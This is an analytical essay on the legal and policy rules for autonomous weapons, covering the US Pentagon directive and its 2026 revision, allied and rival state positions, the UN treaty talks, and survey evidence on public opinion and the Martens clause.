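Supervision is a harder condition to meet. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. On a slow satellite link, a missile that appears late may leave the operator no time to intervene. An operator who learns of the shot only afterwards is not supervising it, and no one can supervise an aircraft whose link the enemy is jamming. The directive doesn't prohibit a drone designed to keep intercepting missiles in those conditions, but the drone would need senior review. Commanders also need approval before using an exempt weapon in that way.

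### Exemption from review is not exemption from law

The exemptions determine how many senior officials examine a weapon before it enters service, but do not affect whether a particular shot is lawful. Paragraph 1.2.b requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to follow the law of war, treaties and rules of engagement. This requirement carried over from the earlier policy, according to the official news report *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Paragraph 2.9.c requires a legal review of each weapon the Pentagon acquires or modifies, exempt or not, and the testing rules also apply to all of them.

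Automatic jamming needs no senior review, but the commander might still have broken the law if it foreseeably caused an airliner to crash. The same applies to a supervised interceptor whose wreckage falls on a crowded street.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review and the requirements attached to it in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the duty to obey the law of war or the separate duty to conduct legal reviews, so both still apply.

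Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the Pentagon's review system works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about how the Pentagon was carrying out the new reviews. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still sharing little. Congress gets more information, because the Pentagon must report to it every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must notify it of any waiver.

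In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but says it does not adequately address the ethical, legal and security concerns. The criticism is fair for strikes on the ground, where a weapon that nobody can supervise could still get through a good process. It is weaker for jamming and interception, where careful testing deals with most of what could go wrong.

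### Whether the directive still stands

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. Just Security treated the update as pending in late July, and the 2023 text appears to have remained the latest published version as of early December. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees could know of a revision before the public does.

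The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would exclude an aircraft that nobody can contact, while a looser one would accept limits set before take-off as sufficient control. The order does not indicate which reading the new directive should adopt.

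The Pentagon must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. If it wants a drone's software to refuse a strike beside a village, it will therefore have to write that rule itself rather than rely on the manufacturer. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the dispute behind this requirement. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

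A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, and whether enemies might deliberately provoke an accident in a country that hosts American bases so that its government would expel American forces. In the radar case, for example, an enemy could place a transmitter that imitates a hostile radar beside an ally's barracks and wait for a drone set to return fire automatically to attack it.

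Some analysts want the revision to widen the definition of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. When the Australian Ghost Bat drone fired, it used data from other aircraft, and a person chose the target. If software on a distant server had chosen the target, a reviewer who examined only the drone would have missed the most important decision.

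### The Senate's proposal on human responsibility

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. According to Liang, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A commander can be responsible for a shot without approving it individually, for example if she authorised it in general terms five hours earlier.

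The draft then lists what a system must have, which would help define the phrase. People must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon must record the data and logic behind each choice of target, much as Leys proposed for weapons that fire in anticipation of an attack. A central register would collect failures and near misses, which would begin to show how often supervisors catch mistakes. The supervision requirement is less clear for a jammed aircraft. If the aircraft only needs a working link at takeoff, the rule adds little when the link is later jammed, which is when automatic fire is most tempting.

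Enforcement could also be weak. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee's shorter version would have the Pentagon update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the content to the department. The committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law, and they do not appear to have done so by early December.

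The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising its drone forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for autonomous warfare is due to begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The command may therefore start operating before the new rules it is supposed to follow are in place.

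### Britain and its allies

JDN 2/11, a British doctrine note from 2011, went further than the American directive on the legal question. It said that an uncrewed aircraft could fire on the basis of its own sensors, without human approval, and be "entirely legal", provided the system could be shown to assess the principles of the law of armed conflict properly and to satisfy the rules of engagement. It described moving to such an aircraft from one that needs permission to fire as only a small technical step.

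This condition would be hard to meet. JDN 2/11 warned that distinction and proportionality would be particularly difficult for a machine, and that testing the software would be slow and extremely expensive. The Ministry of Defence also did not intend at the time to remove people from the chain of command over weapons. It replaced the note in 2017, so the note is evidence of what British officers once thought the law allowed, not of current policy.

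Current British policy puts more emphasis on human involvement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on AI, which require "appropriate human oversight", and its broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which refers to "meaningful human control" achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility.

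The British term "control" sounds stricter than the American "judgment", but how strict either requirement is depends mostly on what counts as "appropriate". If a missile is ten seconds away over open sea, appropriate human involvement might amount to switching the system on. Both formulas would probably permit the same interceptor. They might lead to different decisions on a strike beside a village, but neither government has published an example showing where its limit lies.

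### China, Russia and the states that want a treaty

China has expressed support for banning lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In papers to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and evolves by learning in ways people do not expect. A weapon seems to need all five features to be banned, so almost any aircraft with an off switch would be allowed, including one that automatically bombed radars beside villages. China considers weapons acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

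Russia says existing law is sufficient. It accepts that people should control these weapons, and has told the UN talks that they can do so by limiting the weapons' targets and where and how long they operate, and by being able to deactivate them. But it wants each state to choose its own methods of control. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this position, because if investigators are right that it had no radio link, nobody could have deactivated it after launch.

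Before the November conference, Brazil joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Supporters of a treaty generally favour banning weapons that people cannot adequately control and restricting the rest. An interceptor would normally be restricted rather than banned, so even among governments that want a treaty, the dispute over defensive responses is mostly about the conditions for using them.

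The United States opposes a ban. It has argued that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. In 2023 it issued a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

### What the ICRC and the draft text would allow

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended treaty rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, and forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The rules would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require that a person supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

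These limits suit strikes on the ground but would work badly for interception over a city if applied literally. An automatic interceptor protecting a hospital from a missile operates near civilians, so the treaty might forbid it to fire even when the missile would kill far more people than the interception. Falling debris is a real danger, as the explosion in Bahrain in March 2026 suggests, but a sensible rule would weigh it against the harm from not firing. A treaty could do this by allowing automatic interception near civilians when it is likely to reduce the danger to them. That exception would rarely help the empty aircraft in the radar case, unless the aircraft was likely to crash on the village.

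The requirement that a person can intervene in time would also forbid some interceptions that the American directive allows after senior review, including those by an aircraft whose communications link is jammed. This seems too strict over empty sea.

The UN expert group has been working on a draft that diplomats call the "rolling text" because the chair revises it between sessions. The May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to achieve it. The wording combines the American term "judgment" with the "control" that treaty supporters want, which postpones the disagreement between the two sides.

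The group's 2026 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on loss of life, regardless of whether the weapon attacks or defends. It normally excludes jamming but includes an automatic strike on a crewed radar. Interceptors are harder to classify because their wreckage may kill someone. An explicit rule for interceptors would be clearer than leaving each government to decide whether its own air defences are "lethal".

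### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The November compromise gives states until 2028 to work on an instrument that may or may not be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia, Israel and others opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

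The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see it as either a partial success or a partial failure. Campaigners thought it only postponed the problem for two years.

The Convention is unlikely to produce a strong result because its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for more consultations on these weapons, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does.

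Reuters mentions calls to consider a separate process outside the Convention. States used one for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. A separate treaty could set clear rules on automatic return fire within a few years. It would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, which have the strongest interest in building aircraft that fire back, unless they joined. It might still influence them, because their allies could refuse to take part in operations that broke its rules.

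### What the public thinks

In most surveys, a majority of people oppose autonomous weapons. In 2013 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans, for the political scientist Charli Carpenter, how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous robotic weapons in war; 55% were opposed and 26% were in favour. In December 2018 Ipsos asked people in 26 countries a similar question for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos told them that these weapons, unlike existing drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention; 61% were opposed and 22% were in favour.

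Neither survey question mentioned defence. Someone who hears about autonomous weapons in war probably imagines a robot hunting people rather than a gun firing at a missile. The surveys would record only the opposition of a person who opposes the robot but approves of the gun.

A 2015 online survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, of about 1,000 people from 54 countries, came closer to the distinction. Of the respondents, 67% wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but 85% rejected using them for offensive purposes. At least 18% must therefore have objected to offensive use without supporting a ban, and many of them may have accepted defensive use. The respondents were self-selected and not a representative sample, so the gap between the two answers is more informative than either percentage.

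Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the experiment on identifying aircraft, published two survey experiments in 2016 that varied what Americans read about autonomous weapons before giving their opinion. Opposition fell when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, and people were much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

This result supports automatic defence of people more than automatic defence of machines. Horowitz's participants were more favourable in a situation similar to a drone shooting down a missile heading for a troop transport. His findings give no reason to expect the same approval for a drone that bombs a radar to save itself, because that protects no troops.

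### What officers and AI researchers think

About 430 people, including members of the public, completed the survey that began Arkin's project on ethical robots. Arkin and Lilia Moshkina reported in 2007 that the less control a person had over the decision to use force, the less acceptable respondents found the robot. The respondents were volunteers and had seen none of the systems now in service.

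Carpenter found the strongest opposition among people on active military duty, who would have to fight beside the weapons. This is weak evidence, though. Roughly one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would contain only about five.

In more recent surveys of officers at American war colleges, the Army officer Paul Lushenko found that their trust in military AI depended on its technical performance, its purpose and the degree of human oversight. "Support" or "opposition" is too simple a summary of such views, since an officer might reasonably want every aircraft to release flares automatically but not want any to drop bombs automatically.

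AI researchers are more hostile. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer objected to work on military logistics. The respondents know how software fails, so their opinion carries some weight on reliability, but they have no special authority on whether the law permits a weapon. The survey question also didn't distinguish interceptors from weapons that target people.

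A better survey would present the radar case, state that the aircraft is empty, and describe one of the five responses. It would vary whether villagers or friendly troops are nearby and whether an operator can intervene. If most people accepted the interception but rejected the strike beside the village, a general figure for opposition to autonomous weapons would poorly predict their views on either.

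### Whether public opinion can count as law

Campaigners cite surveys because of the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the modern version in Article 1 of Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that treaties do not cover remain protected by custom, by "the principles of humanity" and by "the dictates of public conscience". The preamble of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has similar wording.

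Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience and that the clause therefore supports a ban. Schmitt replies that the clause only fills gaps, and that detailed rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover these weapons. His reply is strong where those rules give an answer. For example, most people would agree that they prohibit firing at a clinic. But states disagree about whether a person must decide on each attack, and the rules do not clearly settle this, so the clause could have some influence there as a guide to interpretation.

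The International Court of Justice considered a similar claim in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had faced decades of public protest and many critical General Assembly resolutions. The Court called the Martens clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it found no comprehensive ban in customary law, partly because powerful states had continued to rely on nuclear deterrence. A few surveys about autonomous weapons cannot create a ban when that much opposition did not.

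Surveys are also an unreliable measure of public conscience. Horowitz's participants changed their minds after reading about the circumstances, but a legal rule should not depend on how a questionnaire is worded. A dictate of public conscience presumably has to be more settled than a first reaction to an unfamiliar technology, and more widely shared than a majority view in one country.

Public opinion has more effect when it persuades governments to make a rule. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. Public revulsion helped, but the ban became binding because states accepted it in a treaty. The same forum, which still requires consensus, is now considering autonomous weapons.

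The survey results best support campaigners' opposition to machines that choose people to kill. They provide almost no support for opposing automatic jamming or the interception of missiles, which navies have practised for decades without much public objection. An automatic strike on a radar with a crew inside falls between these cases, and no pollster seems to have asked about it.
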